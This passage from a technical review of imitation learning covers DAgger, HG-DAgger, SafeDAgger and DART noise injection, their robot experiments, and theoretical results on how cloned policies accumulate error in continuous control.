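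Their alternative, AggreVaTe, records costs. The learner drives until a random moment, tries an action, and hands over to the expert, who finishes the run. The policy trains on the total cost from that moment on, so it learns to choose actions after which the expert does well. This can mislead the learner when the expert is much more skilled than the learner can become. If the expert can manage a narrow shortcut between cliffs, AggreVaTe will teach the learner to take the shortcut, even though the learner would be safer on the longer route.

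### Labels from people who are not in control

The planner in Super Mario Bros. gives the correct action in any state, without human effort. People are worse at this because, under DAgger, they have to steer a vehicle that doesn't respond to their steering.

In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger to train a small drone to fly through a forest with a single camera. Their pilot avoided trees early, much as the planner jumped early, so the first recordings had no hard turns close to a trunk. In later rounds the drone flew itself while the pilot moved a joystick that had no effect on it. Without seeing the drone respond, he tended to turn too hard, and his reaction time delayed the labels. The team added a line on the screen that showed roughly where his command would take the drone, and let him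 label the video afterwards at a third of its original speed.

DAgger worked with these aids. In indoor tests among artificial trees, the pilot had to intervene less after each round, and not at all after three rounds. The final policy flew about 50 m per failure in a sparse wood, while the pilot had flown over 220 m without hitting a tree. Many of the remaining crashes had little to do with recovery. The tree was outside the camera's narrow view in 29% of them, and another 32% involved branches and other obstacles that were hard to see.

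Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, measured the labeling problem directly. Ten people taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster, starting with 20 demonstrations each by remote control. Each person then gave 40 more demonstrations in the same way and also watched half-speed video of 40 of the robot's own attempts, marking what it should have done. The order of these two tasks varied between people. Policies trained only on remote-control demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained on the first 20 demonstrations plus the video labels.

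Five of the participants then labeled motions they had performed themselves. The correlation between their labels and their original commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending and retracting the arm. DAgger's labels in this study therefore came from people who could not reliably report what they would do when steering.

Letting the person steer some of the time, with β between 0 and 1, may make things worse. Control then switches at random between the person and the learner, and the vehicle seems to respond late. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) compare this to a pilot who overcorrects because the aircraft doesn't follow the controls. In their driving simulations, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds as β fell. They suspect that deteriorating labels caused this, but they did not test it separately.

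### Useless and dangerous states

An untrained policy also reaches states that a trained one does not need to visit. In Laskey and colleagues' study, the robot's early attempts wandered over much of the table, and some of the states it reached required backing up or suddenly changing direction. Policies trained on these attempts had larger errors on held-out examples (for arm extension, 3.4 mm versus 2.1 mm).

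A simulation in the same paper shows how this can do lasting harm. A point has to move to a target, and it is four times heavier in one distant corner than elsewhere. The expert never enters that corner, but DAgger's early policies do, and the actions the expert recommends there follow a different formula. The learner can represent only one linear formula, so it fits a compromise between the two and never matches the expert. Plain cloning does match the expert, because its training data never includes the corner.

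DAgger's advantage over cloning depends on the learner's model. In 100 random grid worlds, Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger clearly beat cloning with a linear model, but the two performed equally with a deep decision tree able to represent the expert's policy. The kart and Mario experiments both used linear models, so DAgger may add less to a large neural network than their results suggest. But cloning also had an advantage in the grid worlds because the expert's demonstrations already included recoveries. The robot moved in a random wrong direction 16% of the time, even when the expert controlled it.

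On a real machine, a bad early policy can also cause a crash. The drone's pilot took over or forced an emergency landing when a collision was near, so the data lacked some of the states DAgger would have used. The guarantee still applies if some policy can stay within the safe region.

### Handing control to the expert

SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger address these objections by letting the expert drive when the learner is in trouble, but they differ in who decides when the expert takes over.

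In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) use a second network, which they call a safety policy, to decide when the expert should take over. Without querying the expert, it predicts whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, which classed about a fifth of the initial examples as unsafe. When the safety policy predicts a larger difference, the expert takes over, and only those moments are added to the training data.

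In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 examples in three rounds. Ordinary DAgger collected up to 390,000 states per round, equivalent to about three and a half hours of driving at the simulator's 30 control steps per second, and it requires a label for every state. To compare the policies fairly, Zhang and Cho trained the DAgger policy on random subsets of the same sizes as SafeDAgger's. SafeDAgger's policy improved faster and drove the test tracks perfectly after the third round, so the choice of states mattered as well as their number. Because the expert was a program, the experiment did not test how well a person copes with sudden handovers.

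In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version by Kelly and colleagues, the policy drives until the human judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The human then takes over, steers back to safety, and returns control. Only the human's actions during the takeover become training data. The human feels the vehicle respond to these actions, as in an ordinary demonstration, so the labels should be about as good.

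Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. All policies started from 10,000 labels of ordinary driving, and the interactive methods then added up to five rounds of 2,000 labels each. Plain cloning received the same amount of additional data from the expert. In the test drives, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, while HG-DAgger's stayed on the road and had no collisions. Kelly and colleagues caution that there were too few test drives for statistical confidence.

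HG-DAgger gives up some of DAgger's coverage. A person takes over only after noticing a problem, so no one labels the moments when the policy began to go wrong. The policy learns how to return from the edge of the road but may not learn to stop drifting towards it. The method also does not work where things go wrong faster than a person can react.

Someone also has to watch the whole time. Robot-gated methods such as SafeDAgger avoid this, but according to *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), earlier ones needed settings tuned for each task or an intervention rate fixed by hand. Kelly and colleagues had suggested learning a threshold from the human. They trained several networks, measured how much the networks' outputs disagreed whenever the driver took over, and set the threshold to the average of the later values. In simulation, policies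 that started in states with disagreement above this threshold collided about 12 times as often as those that started below it.

### Costs and success rates on robots in 2025 and 2026

Recent robot projects mostly use "DAgger" to mean rounds of human takeovers, as in HG-DAgger, and seldom have anyone label every state. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes this as a shift from complete demonstrations to help where policies fail. It covers IntervenGen, which automatically generates more corrections from a few human ones, and CR-DAgger, which lets the operator gently push the arm off its course while the policy keeps running.

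Corrections can greatly improve performance on difficult tasks. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), robots folded a box and hung up a jacket. A policy trained on human demonstrations completed 7% of the steps on average, rising to 51% after one round of corrections and 80% after two. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) also covers box folding, and its pretrained model never succeeded on the real robot. Each round of corrections in that paper used about 1 to 1.5 hours of data. Collecting more demonstrations under a strict common procedure would probably have helped too, but the paper rejects this as too expensive to repeat for every dexterous task.

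In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that average success on four real-robot tasks rose from 23.8% to 77.5%. On one task, the human intervention rate fell from 87.5% in the first round to zero in the fourth. A language-model agent monitored the robots and called a person only when automatic recovery was unavailable or had failed, so one operator could supervise several stations. The policies also trained on the robots' own successful runs, so the gain doesn't come from human corrections alone.

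Other results are much less favorable. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, trained policies on 45 demonstrations and then ran five rounds of HG-DAgger with 15 episodes each. The final policies succeeded in 15% of attempts at scooping almonds into a bag and 40% at putting a can in a cupboard. Blending the human's command with the policy's during takeovers, in roughly equal parts on average, and training on the blended action raised success to 50% and 70%. Each task had 20 attempts, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain, but blending did better in every round on both tasks.

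With blending, the transitions into and out of the takeovers were smoother, and the corrective motions stayed closer to those in the existing training data. Either change might explain the difference. The difference also suggests that more matters than whether the human's action is correct, since a jerky correction from an unfamiliar position may be hard for a policy to learn.

The two people who provided those corrections were experienced operators who co-wrote the paper. When 14 novices provided them instead, HG-DAgger reduced the almond-scooping policy's success rate to zero. So the full control that HG-DAgger gives people does not guarantee good labels. The version of HG-DAgger in *ROVE* (2026), a project on humanoid robots, treats every action of an intervening human as a good example, so a clumsy correction counts as much as a skillful one.

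These projects differ on whether to train on the policy's own actions before and after a takeover. The original DAgger replaces all those actions with the expert's labels. When people label only their takeovers, engineers have to either discard the rest of the run or train the policy to copy it, errors included. In *Pixel-UMI*, training on complete corrected runs gave 80% task progress after two rounds, compared with 70% for the takeovers alone. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* reports the best results from keeping whole runs but giving the takeovers extra weight. But on Smith and colleagues' real robot, including the policy's own segments lowered its performance, probably because those segments were of poor quality. Liu and colleagues keep the runs that the robot completed by itself, exclude the segments in which it failed, and train a separate recovery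 policy on corrections, some of which first undo the error.

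## DART and noise added while the expert demonstrates

DAgger finds off-course states by letting a half-trained policy control the machine. That can be dangerous, and people often label the policy's mistakes poorly. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) proposed *DART* (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), which reaches such states while the expert stays in control. As the expert demonstrates, software adds a small random disturbance to each command before the robot carries it out. The robot strays a little, and the expert has to correct it to finish the task.

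DART records the command the expert gave, not the disturbed one the robot carried out. If the software turns a car slightly to the right, the learner trains on the off-course state and the driver's correction to the left, but not on the turn to the right. DAgger also trains the learner on recoveries without training it on the errors that led to them.

Pomerleau had rejected having the driver swerve deliberately to train ALVINN, because someone would have had to switch learning off during each swerve. With DART, the software makes the car swerve, so all of the driver's own commands are worth recording. The driver also sees the car respond to her commands, unlike the people who labeled videos in the DART group's 2016 study.

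### Fitting the noise to the learner's errors

The disturbances should lead to the states that the trained robot will reach through its own errors. Laskey and colleagues give a bound on the mismatch. If the error at each step lies between 0 and 1, the learner's total error when it runs by itself differs from its total error on the noisy demonstrations by at most

T × √(D/2)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the robot's runs differ in probability from the demonstrations. Without noise, an expert who always responds the same way never produces a run in which the robot deviates, so D is infinite, like Spencer and colleagues' ratio C for states the expert never visits. Gaussian (bell-curve) noise makes every action possible and D finite. But even a tiny amount of noise achieves that, so the theorem doesn't settle how much to add.

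The ideal noise depends on the errors of the final policy, which doesn't exist until the data is complete. DART therefore works in rounds. It trains a learner on the first demonstrations, measures the learner's errors, fits the noise to them, and applies that noise to the next batch. It then trains the final policy on all the batches.

Write xₜ for the state at step t, π̂ for the current learner and π* for the expert. The learner's error is the vector eₜ = π̂(xₜ) − π*(xₜ). The fitted covariance matrix, which describes how large the noise is in each direction, is

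Σ̂ = (1/T) × E[ ∑ₜ eₜeₜ′ ]

Here the sum runs over the T steps of a run, E is the average over demonstrations, and the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. DART then rescales the matrix:

Σ = α / (T × tr(Σ̂)) × Σ̂

The trace tr(Σ̂), the sum of the diagonal entries, is the learner's average squared error per step. The number α is the engineers' guess at the total squared error the final robot will make over a run. The noise therefore gets its shape from the learner's errors and its size from α.

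Suppose a learner that moves a gripper errs mostly sideways. Its sideways and forward errors in four test states, in millimeters, are (4, 1), (−4, 1), (4, −1) and (−4, −1). The average squared error is 16 sideways and 1 forward, and the cross terms cancel, so Σ̂ has 16 and 1 on its diagonal and a trace of 17. Over a run of 100 steps, the total squared error is 1,700. If the engineers expect the final robot to accumulate three times that, α is 5,100 and Σ is 3 × Σ̂, with 48 and 3 on its diagonal. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 6.9 mm sideways and 1.7 mm forward. If noise of the same total size were spread evenly, its standard deviation would be about 5 mm in both directions, and the expert would spend much more effort correcting forward errors of a size the learner rarely makes.

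The fit leaves out some features of real errors. The noise averages zero, so a learner that always errs 4 mm to the right gets the same noise as one that errs 4 mm to either side equally often. DART also draws a new disturbance at every step, and many of these cancel out. Over 25 uncorrected steps, random pushes with a standard deviation of 4 mm typically move the gripper about 20 mm, while a constant 4 mm error moves it 100 mm. In a shorter article also called *DART*, Laskey, Lee and Goldberg (2017) wrote that they were considering noise models that better capture how a robot's errors develop over time.

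### Simulated walking

Laskey and colleagues first tested DART on four simulated bodies that had to move forward without falling: Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid. The expert was a neural network trained on the task with reinforcement learning. The learner had the same architecture, so it could represent the expert exactly, but it received only 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration.

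DART matched DAgger's performance on all four bodies, while plain cloning fell short on Walker and Humanoid. DART and DAgger differed most in the computing time they needed and the reward earned during data collection. On Humanoid, DART needed about a third of DAgger's computing time, because DAgger retrained its policy after every demonstration. Retraining less often to save time considerably lowered DAgger's performance on Humanoid. During collection, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5%. The policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert, which could mean a lot of falls on a physical robot.

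Noise of equal size in every direction did badly in these tests and led to unsafe policies. Laskey and colleagues took this as evidence that the noise needs optimizing, but a second test in the paper's appendix suggests that size mattered more than shape. In that test, they scaled random covariance matrices to fixed levels of total variance. At a total of 0.5, these performed about as well as DART, but much smaller or larger totals could make the learner's errors drastically worse. The equal noise in the main test had a variance of 1 in every direction, for a total of 3 in Hopper and 17 in Humanoid, so it may have been too strong. For certain control systems, the 2025 paper on action chunking and exploratory data collection proves that plain noise is enough.

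### Four people teaching a robot to reach a bottle

Unlike a program, a person may respond incorrectly if their commands are disturbed too much, so Laskey and colleagues ran a study with four people who had experience in robotics but not in imitation learning. The participants taught a Toyota household robot to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard by pushing boxes and other bottles out of the way.

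Each person gave 10 demonstrations without noise, from which the team estimated the learner's errors. Each person then gave 30 more under each of three conditions: no noise, noise scaled to three times the learner's measured squared error, and noise scaled to six times that error. The order of the conditions varied between people. Every policy trained on 40 demonstrations and made 20 attempts from different starting arrangements. An attempt succeeded if the robot identified the bottle and cleared a path to it. The person judging each attempt didn't know which policy was running.

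Plain cloning succeeded in 49% of attempts, compared with 79% with the weaker noise and 72% with the stronger noise. The paper's headline gain of 62% is relative to the cloning rate and amounts to 30 percentage points. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the human demonstrators, but with so few attempts, the seven-point difference between the noise levels could easily be chance. The study did not include DAgger, so it doesn't show whether DART or DAgger works better with human teachers.

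### A bed-making robot that learned to try again

*Learning Robust Bed Making using Deep Imitation Learning with DART* (Laskey, Powers and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to a robot that pulls a sheet over a half-size bed. The robot learns to make two decisions: where in the camera image to grasp the sheet and, after pulling, whether to try again or move to the other side of the bed.

The team added noise only to the grasp point, because they expected the second decision to have little error. They fitted the noise to the first 10 demonstrations and scaled it to match the error of about 30 pixels known from earlier experiments. On this real robot, as in the lopsided case from the worked example, the fitted noise was wider in one direction. It was wider horizontally because the corner of the sheet varied more in that direction and was harder for the learner to predict.

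After 50 demonstrations, the robot covered 96% of the bed even with unfamiliar objects lying on it. The shorter article reports 97% for DART and 63% for plain cloning. It also reports that the cloned policy had trouble with the second decision, whether the pull had succeeded, which the team had expected to be easy. The first pull nearly always worked in clean demonstrations, so the policy had few examples of failed pulls and tended to classify them as successes. Adding noise to the movement caused badly placed grasps and more failed pulls, so the demonstrations included more examples of the human deciding to try again.

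### How much noise is useful

If the noise is too weak, the robot stays close to the clean demonstrations and the learner gains little. Strong noise can cause damage or push the robot so far that the expert can't correct it well. The right noise level also changes as the learner improves. DART's theoretical analysis assumes that noise doesn't affect the expert's choices, and Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for people.

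In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) measured this change on a simulated three-jointed arm that moves in a plane and reaches past obstacles. A planning program took over when the policy was in trouble, as in HG-DAgger. Wang and Kantor then shifted states from these takeovers by random amounts and computed motions leading back to the recorded path. The expert never had to act under noise, so the experiment tests how far off course the examples should be rather than how well an expert copes with noise. The table gives average success rates in percent, with noise in multiples of the arm's typical movement per step.

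| Noise | After round 1 | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| 2 | 81.9 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| 4 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| 8 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.8 |

All noise levels helped at first, but by round 5 the strongest was worse than adding no noise. Over five repetitions, the best level was always between 8 and 16 in the first round and between 2 and 4 by the fourth. This is probably because a better policy makes smaller errors, so strong noise produces examples in states the policy no longer reaches. Wang and Kantor's method estimates the noise from the policy's predictions and did about as well as the best fixed level, without a search over noise levels.

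They also point out a problem with measuring error as distance from the expert. If the expert passes an obstacle on the right and the learner would pass it on the left, both choices are fine, but DART's formula counts the difference as a large sideways error and would add strong sideways noise just where the robot has to avoid a collision.

### A 2026 test on a real robot arm

In *Robotic Data Inoculation*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared clean demonstrations on a real arm with demonstrations given under two kinds of disturbance. The tasks were to push a USB-C cable through a tight hole, balance two cubes on a third, and pull a keycap off a keyboard. Three operators collected five separate datasets per condition for the cable and keycap tasks, and nine for the cubes. Each dataset produced one cloned policy, which made 20 attempts.

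The random noise shifted each movement command by up to 1.5 mm along each axis, or 3 mm in the keycap task. Early trials had shown that people can't react to noise that changes too quickly, so the software held each shift for half a second, or five commands. In the cable and cube tasks, an uncorrected shift could therefore build up to 7.5 mm along each axis.

The other kind of disturbance came from a second policy, which learned during collection to adjust the operator's commands so that the task would succeed. Early in its training it was often wrong, and the operator had to correct it. Li and colleagues expected its errors to resemble those of the final policy, since both learn from the same data. Average success rates for the cloned policies were:

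| Task | Clean | Random noise | Learned disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Cubes | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Keycap | 63% | 69% | 72% |

The evidence for random noise is weak here. Its largest gain, 11 points on the cable, is about the size of the statistical uncertainty, because results varied widely between datasets. When Li and colleagues trained policies with offline reinforcement learning on the same keycap data, random noise lowered success from 81% to 67%. However, this was not a test of DART, because they chose the noise level by hand instead of fitting it to the learner's errors.

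The learned disturbance did clearly better than clean demonstrations on the cable. One reason may be that the corrections came when failures were likely. In the cube task, nearly all failures happen when the robot places and releases the cubes, and most of the corrections to the learned disturbance came in that phase. With random noise, many came while the arm was moving away afterwards, when little can go wrong. DART's fitted noise would partly share this weakness because it averages the learner's errors over the whole run. But the learned disturbance also helped the operators, who eventually succeeded more often with it than without it, so some of its advantage may come from better demonstrations rather than more recoveries.

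*Adaptor* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of adding noise from DART for robots that assist a human operator, but adds it to already recorded motions to imitate the habits of different people. The demonstrators can't respond to this noise, so it produces no new corrections.

### Errors of judgment

Adding noise to motor commands makes a robot's movements less accurate but doesn't change which action the expert intended. If the expert reaches for the mustard bottle and the software shifts the gripper by 5 mm, the robot still reaches for the mustard, slightly off course. To learn to recover from picking up ketchup by mistake, the robot needs a demonstration in which it is holding the ketchup and the expert puts it back.

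DART also has a version for discrete actions. With probability ε, the software replaces the expert's choice with a random alternative, and the fitted ε is the fraction of steps at which learner and expert disagree. In principle, this could send a robot toward the wrong bottle, but if the software draws again at every step, the robot will usually follow the expert's choice at the next one, whereas a robot that has misidentified a bottle may keep reaching for it.

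Engineers also add no noise to some commands because the errors would be too disruptive. Li and colleagues left the opening and closing of the gripper free of noise, since doing either at random usually ruins the task. Their noise could therefore make a placement crooked but could not make the gripper let go too early. In the bed-making project, the researchers added no noise to the decision to try again or move on. The demonstrations included failed pulls followed by another attempt, but the noise produced no examples of the robot leaving a badly stretched sheet and having to come back.

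## Control systems in which a flawless record is not enough

DAgger requires the expert to label the learner's mistakes, and DART requires the expert to work against a disturbance. Whether this extra work is worthwhile depends on how much a learner loses by training on clean demonstrations alone, and theorists have reached very different answers. Foster and colleagues prove that a cloned policy can do as well over a long run as over a short one. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that its error can grow exponentially with the length of the run. The two results don't conflict because they use different measures of closeness to the expert.

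### Whole runs as single examples

In the T²ε bound, one factor of T counts the steps at which a first mistake can happen. Foster and colleagues show that this factor is often avoidable. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, it is in states the expert would also have reached. If the expert always responds the same way, the chance that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same whether the learner or the expert is in control. Call this chance q. If a run can be worth at most R, the learner falls short of the expert by at most R × q.

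A counting argument for a simple case shows why q need not grow with T. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and 1,000 recorded runs. A candidate that disagrees with the expert at least once in a fraction q of all runs will match every recording with probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. For q = 0.01 this is about 0.00004, so the chance that any of the 1,000 candidates is this bad and still matches every recording is less than 5%, however many steps each run has.

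The full proof also covers policies that assign probabilities to actions. It uses the logarithmic loss, which adds up −log of the probability that the policy gives to each of the expert's actions. Over a run, this sum measures how probable the policy makes the entire recorded sequence of actions, so training fits complete runs. With N candidate policies and n recorded runs, the learner's shortfall is at most

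8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where δ is the chance that the bound fails.

If a run has a fixed total value, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the bound doesn't depend on T. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall can grow in proportion to T, but not T². The model also has to be able to represent the expert's policy, and it has to use the same parameters at every step. With a separate policy for each step, log N grows with T and the quadratic growth can return. An expert who acts partly at random is harder to copy. If each step can earn up to 1, the number of demonstrations needed to copy such an expert grows with T² in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert.

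Foster and colleagues also compare cloning with DAgger. In the same terms, DAgger's bound is proportional to uT × log N / n, where u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause. When one set of parameters serves every step, this improves on cloning only if u is well below 1. They construct a problem with two states and u = 1 in which no method, even with access to the expert, can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a fixed multiple of T/n. They caution that DAgger may still help in practice, for example when the model can't represent the expert.

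None of this teaches the learner to recover from mistakes. The bound holds even if every run in which the learner disagrees with the expert loses its entire value, and cloning does well only because such runs are rare.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged body, and on the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the length of the runs and scaled the reward to keep the total comparable. The cloned policy's shortfall didn't grow as runs got longer on Walker2d, and it shrank slightly on BeamRider. Tests on text generation gave broadly similar but less clear results.

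### Commands that are never exactly right

Simchowitz and colleagues study systems whose commands are real numbers, such as a steering angle or a motor's force. They call a system stable if the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially. Two copies of a stable system that start slightly apart and receive the same commands soon reach almost the same state. In their main theorem, the system is stable both when left to itself and with the expert in control, and the expert is deterministic, with commands that change smoothly with the state.

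Even so, they prove that some problems of this kind defeat every method that learns only from the expert's recordings. If the learner's error on the expert's states is about ε, its error when it runs by itself can reach at least a constant times

1.05ᵀ × ε

up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for a run of 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The theorem covers any policy that chooses its command smoothly from the current state, including one that adds random noise of a fixed kind. It applies to offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning, even if the learning algorithm knows the reward. For systems that are unstable when left to themselves, a second theorem replaces 1.05 with 2 and drops the restrictions on the policy.

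Foster and colleagues' argument does not rule this out because it counts any difference from the expert's action as a disagreement. A player with four buttons can press exactly the right one, but a learner that steers at 3.1001° when the expert steers at 3.1° has disagreed. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner that has to reproduce a curve of limited steepness from n exact points on it. The learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, but in the worst case it almost never gives exactly the right value at a new point. Its chance of disagreeing somewhere in a run is then 1, however many recordings it has. The bound R × q still holds, but it does not rule out the learner losing everything.

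Engineers could round the steering angle to the nearest tenth of a degree, which would make exact agreement possible again. But rounding introduces its own error, which can also grow exponentially in the systems that Simchowitz and colleagues construct.

Their theorems concern the worst case and don't show that ordinary robots behave this badly. Foster and colleagues saw no growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous commands. The theorems do rule out a general guarantee that a small error on the expert's states will stay small once the learner is in control.

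### A one-line example

A system with a single number as its state illustrates the problem. Let x be the deviation from the desired position, u the command, and x′ the deviation one step later:

x′ = 1.1x + u

Without a command, a deviation grows by 10% per step. The expert uses u = −0.6x, which halves the deviation at every step (x′ = 0.5x).

If the recorded expert starts at exactly x = 0, the state and the command both stay at 0, so every example in the data is the pair (0, 0). A policy that always outputs 0 has zero error on both the training and held-out data, and more recordings from the same start would not change this. But if something nudges the system to x = 0.001, this policy lets the deviation grow to 0.001 × 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14, in 100 steps. With the expert in control, the deviation would fall below a millionth within 10 steps.

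The only number missing from the recordings is the coefficient −0.6, and a little noise is enough to reveal it. If software adds 0.01 to the expert's command while x is 0, the next state is 0.01. The expert responds with −0.006, which adds the pair (0.01, −0.006) to the data. The line through (0, 0) and this point has a slope of −0.6. The learner doesn't need the exact value, since any coefficient between −2.1 and −0.1 makes deviations shrink.

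### Two stable systems with identical recordings

This example is unstable when left to itself, so it's not surprising that ignoring a deviation ends badly. Simchowitz and colleagues' main theorem concerns systems that would settle down on their own, and there the trouble comes from copying the expert. Their proof uses a pair of systems that a learner can't tell apart. Each has a state of two numbers, p and q, and two commands, u and v. With the one free parameter in their construction set to 0.4, the systems and their experts are:

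| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.4p + 0.6q + u | −0.9p + 0.6q + u |
| Next q | −0.6p + 0.2q + v | 0.2q + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4p − 0.6q | 0.9p − 0.6q |
| Expert's v | 0.6p | 0 |

Each system is stable both without commands and with its own expert. If a run starts with p = 0, both experts give u = −0.6q and v = 0. Then p remains 0, and q shrinks to a fifth of its value at every step. The recordings are identical, so the learner can't tell from them which system it is in.

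A learner that matches them near zero must use u = ap − 0.6q, but the data do not determine a. Each step then multiplies a small deviation in p by 1.4 + a in System 1 and by a − 0.9 in System 2. The deviation shrinks in System 1 only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in System 2 only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the deviation grow by 15% per step in either system, which multiplies it by about 1.2 million over 100 steps.

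In System 1, copying the expert can do more harm than doing nothing. When p rises, it pushes q down, and the lower q then pulls p back. The command −0.6q cancels this pull. The expert compensates with −1.4p, but p is 0 throughout the recordings, so the learner copies only the −0.6q term. A policy that always outputs 0 would be safe in both systems, but it would not match the expert's recorded commands.

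Here the learner causes the first deviation itself, rather than an outside nudge as in the one-line example. Half of the training runs start in a different region, around p = 3, where the right command brings p to 0 in one step but is a complicated function of the state. The learner can only approximate this function, so p ends up slightly off 0. More data make this first error smaller but don't reduce its growth afterwards. The argument also depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to commands. If it knew, it could consider only policies that keep the true system stable.

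Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on a system built this way. As training continued, the cloned network's held-out error kept falling, but its control performance got worse. Random commands eventually did better than every learned policy because the system always settled again. Diffusion Policy, which refines random numbers into an action, did better than ordinary cloning.

Policies outside the theorem's restrictions can sometimes avoid this failure. In a simpler system from the paper, x′ is either ρx + u or −ρx + u, with ρ greater than 1, and the learner doesn't know which. It can alternate between the commands −ρx and ρx, one of which will bring x to 0 within two steps. A policy with memory could instead infer the sign from the effect of its last command. But for unstable systems with enough dimensions, the second theorem rules out every such strategy, and only different data can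 help.

### Acting without looking

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* shows that action chunks, in which the learner acts for several steps without a new observation, are a practical remedy for systems that are stable by themselves. They help when the learner drifts off course in System 1 because its reactions make the deviation grow.

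A learner with a = 0 ignores p. If it observes the state at every step, a deviation in p grows by a factor of 1.4 each time, and by about 840 over 20 steps. The learner could instead plan 20 commands at once from the current q, following the sequence in the recordings (−0.6q, −0.12q, −0.024q and so on). If p = 0.001 and q = 0 at the start, all 20 commands are 0, and the system settles by itself. After 20 steps, p has fallen to about 0.00018, and each further chunk of 20 commands reduces it by the same factor. But with chunks of 9 steps or fewer, p would be larger at the end of each chunk than at the beginning.

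The paper proves a general version of this. Once chunks exceed a certain length, the error over a whole run is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, and the constant doesn't depend on T. The required length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe how sensitive the system and the policy are. The proof assumes that the planned commands would stabilize some model of the system, which need not be the correct one. It also assumes that the policy executes the chunk, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a policy that predicts 20 commands but carries out only the first before observing the system again.

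In the paper's experiments on a simulated arm that has to hang up a tool, executing somewhat longer chunks of commands raised the success rate sharply, while predicting further ahead mattered less. The demonstrations came from a deterministic program and the policy received the full state, so the chunks weren't helping it cope with inconsistent experts or hidden information. Very long chunks did worse. At 20 commands per second, the arm runs for 1.6 seconds without new observations during a chunk of 32.

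Chunks suited the arm because its commands were target positions, and a fast low-level controller moved the arm to each target and held it there, which made the system stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated body, has no such controller, and chunks ruined the policy's performance there. Chunks therefore leave recovery to the system rather than teaching it to the policy.

### Plain noise on the expert's commands

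Systems that don't settle by themselves need different demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's states are spread out smoothly enough in every direction and the expert can stabilize the system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* proves that weaker conditions are enough. In its method, engineers collect demonstrations as in DART, but they add random noise of a fixed size in only some of the runs, then train once on all the data, without having to estimate the learner's errors.

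With σ for the size of the noise, and half of the runs left clean, the error over a run is at most

constant × (T / σ²) × error on the mixed data

The growth with T is now linear. The theorem assumes that the expert can bring the system back after a disturbance, that the system and the policies are smooth, and that the noise isn't too large.

Noise of the same size in every direction works because a learner's wrong command and a random disturbance both act through the commands, so the system magnifies both in the same directions. Where a small error would soon become large, noise also spreads the demonstrations widely, which gives the learner plenty of examples. The learner gets few examples in directions where noise barely moves the state, but this does little harm because its own errors barely move the state there either.

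The clean runs are necessary too. In the system x′ = x + u, where x has many dimensions, the expert's command u = −x returns the state to 0 in one step. With noise, each new state equals the latest disturbance. In many dimensions, random disturbances have almost the same length, so the recorded states form a thin shell around 0, with none near the center. A policy can match the expert everywhere on the shell and still be wrong at 0, where the undisturbed expert spends nearly all its time. A clean run would reveal this error because it reaches 0 after one step.

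The paper compared plain noise with DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, again using programs trained by reinforcement learning as the experts. Runs lasted up to 300 steps. DAgger and DART divided their demonstrations into five rounds, while plain noise used a single batch, half of it noise-free. On HalfCheetah, plain noise, when strong enough, did about as well as the other two methods and better than cloning without noise. On Humanoid, plain noise did better than both. The paper attributes DAgger's weaker result to poor runs by the half-trained policy, and DART's to noise that was too lopsided.

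Equal noise did badly on Humanoid in DART's original tests, probably because it was much stronger. Its total variance was 17, compared with at most about 0.06 in the newer experiment, although the two versions of the simulation may not scale commands the same way. The newer experiment also capped the noise with falls in mind, at a level where the expert still completed about 80% of the possible steps. So equal noise can replace fitted noise, but someone still has to find a suitable level.

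Two further tests on HalfCheetah support the details of the method. Performance collapsed when the data contained the disturbed commands instead of the commands the expert intended. The share of clean runs made little difference once there were enough noisy runs.

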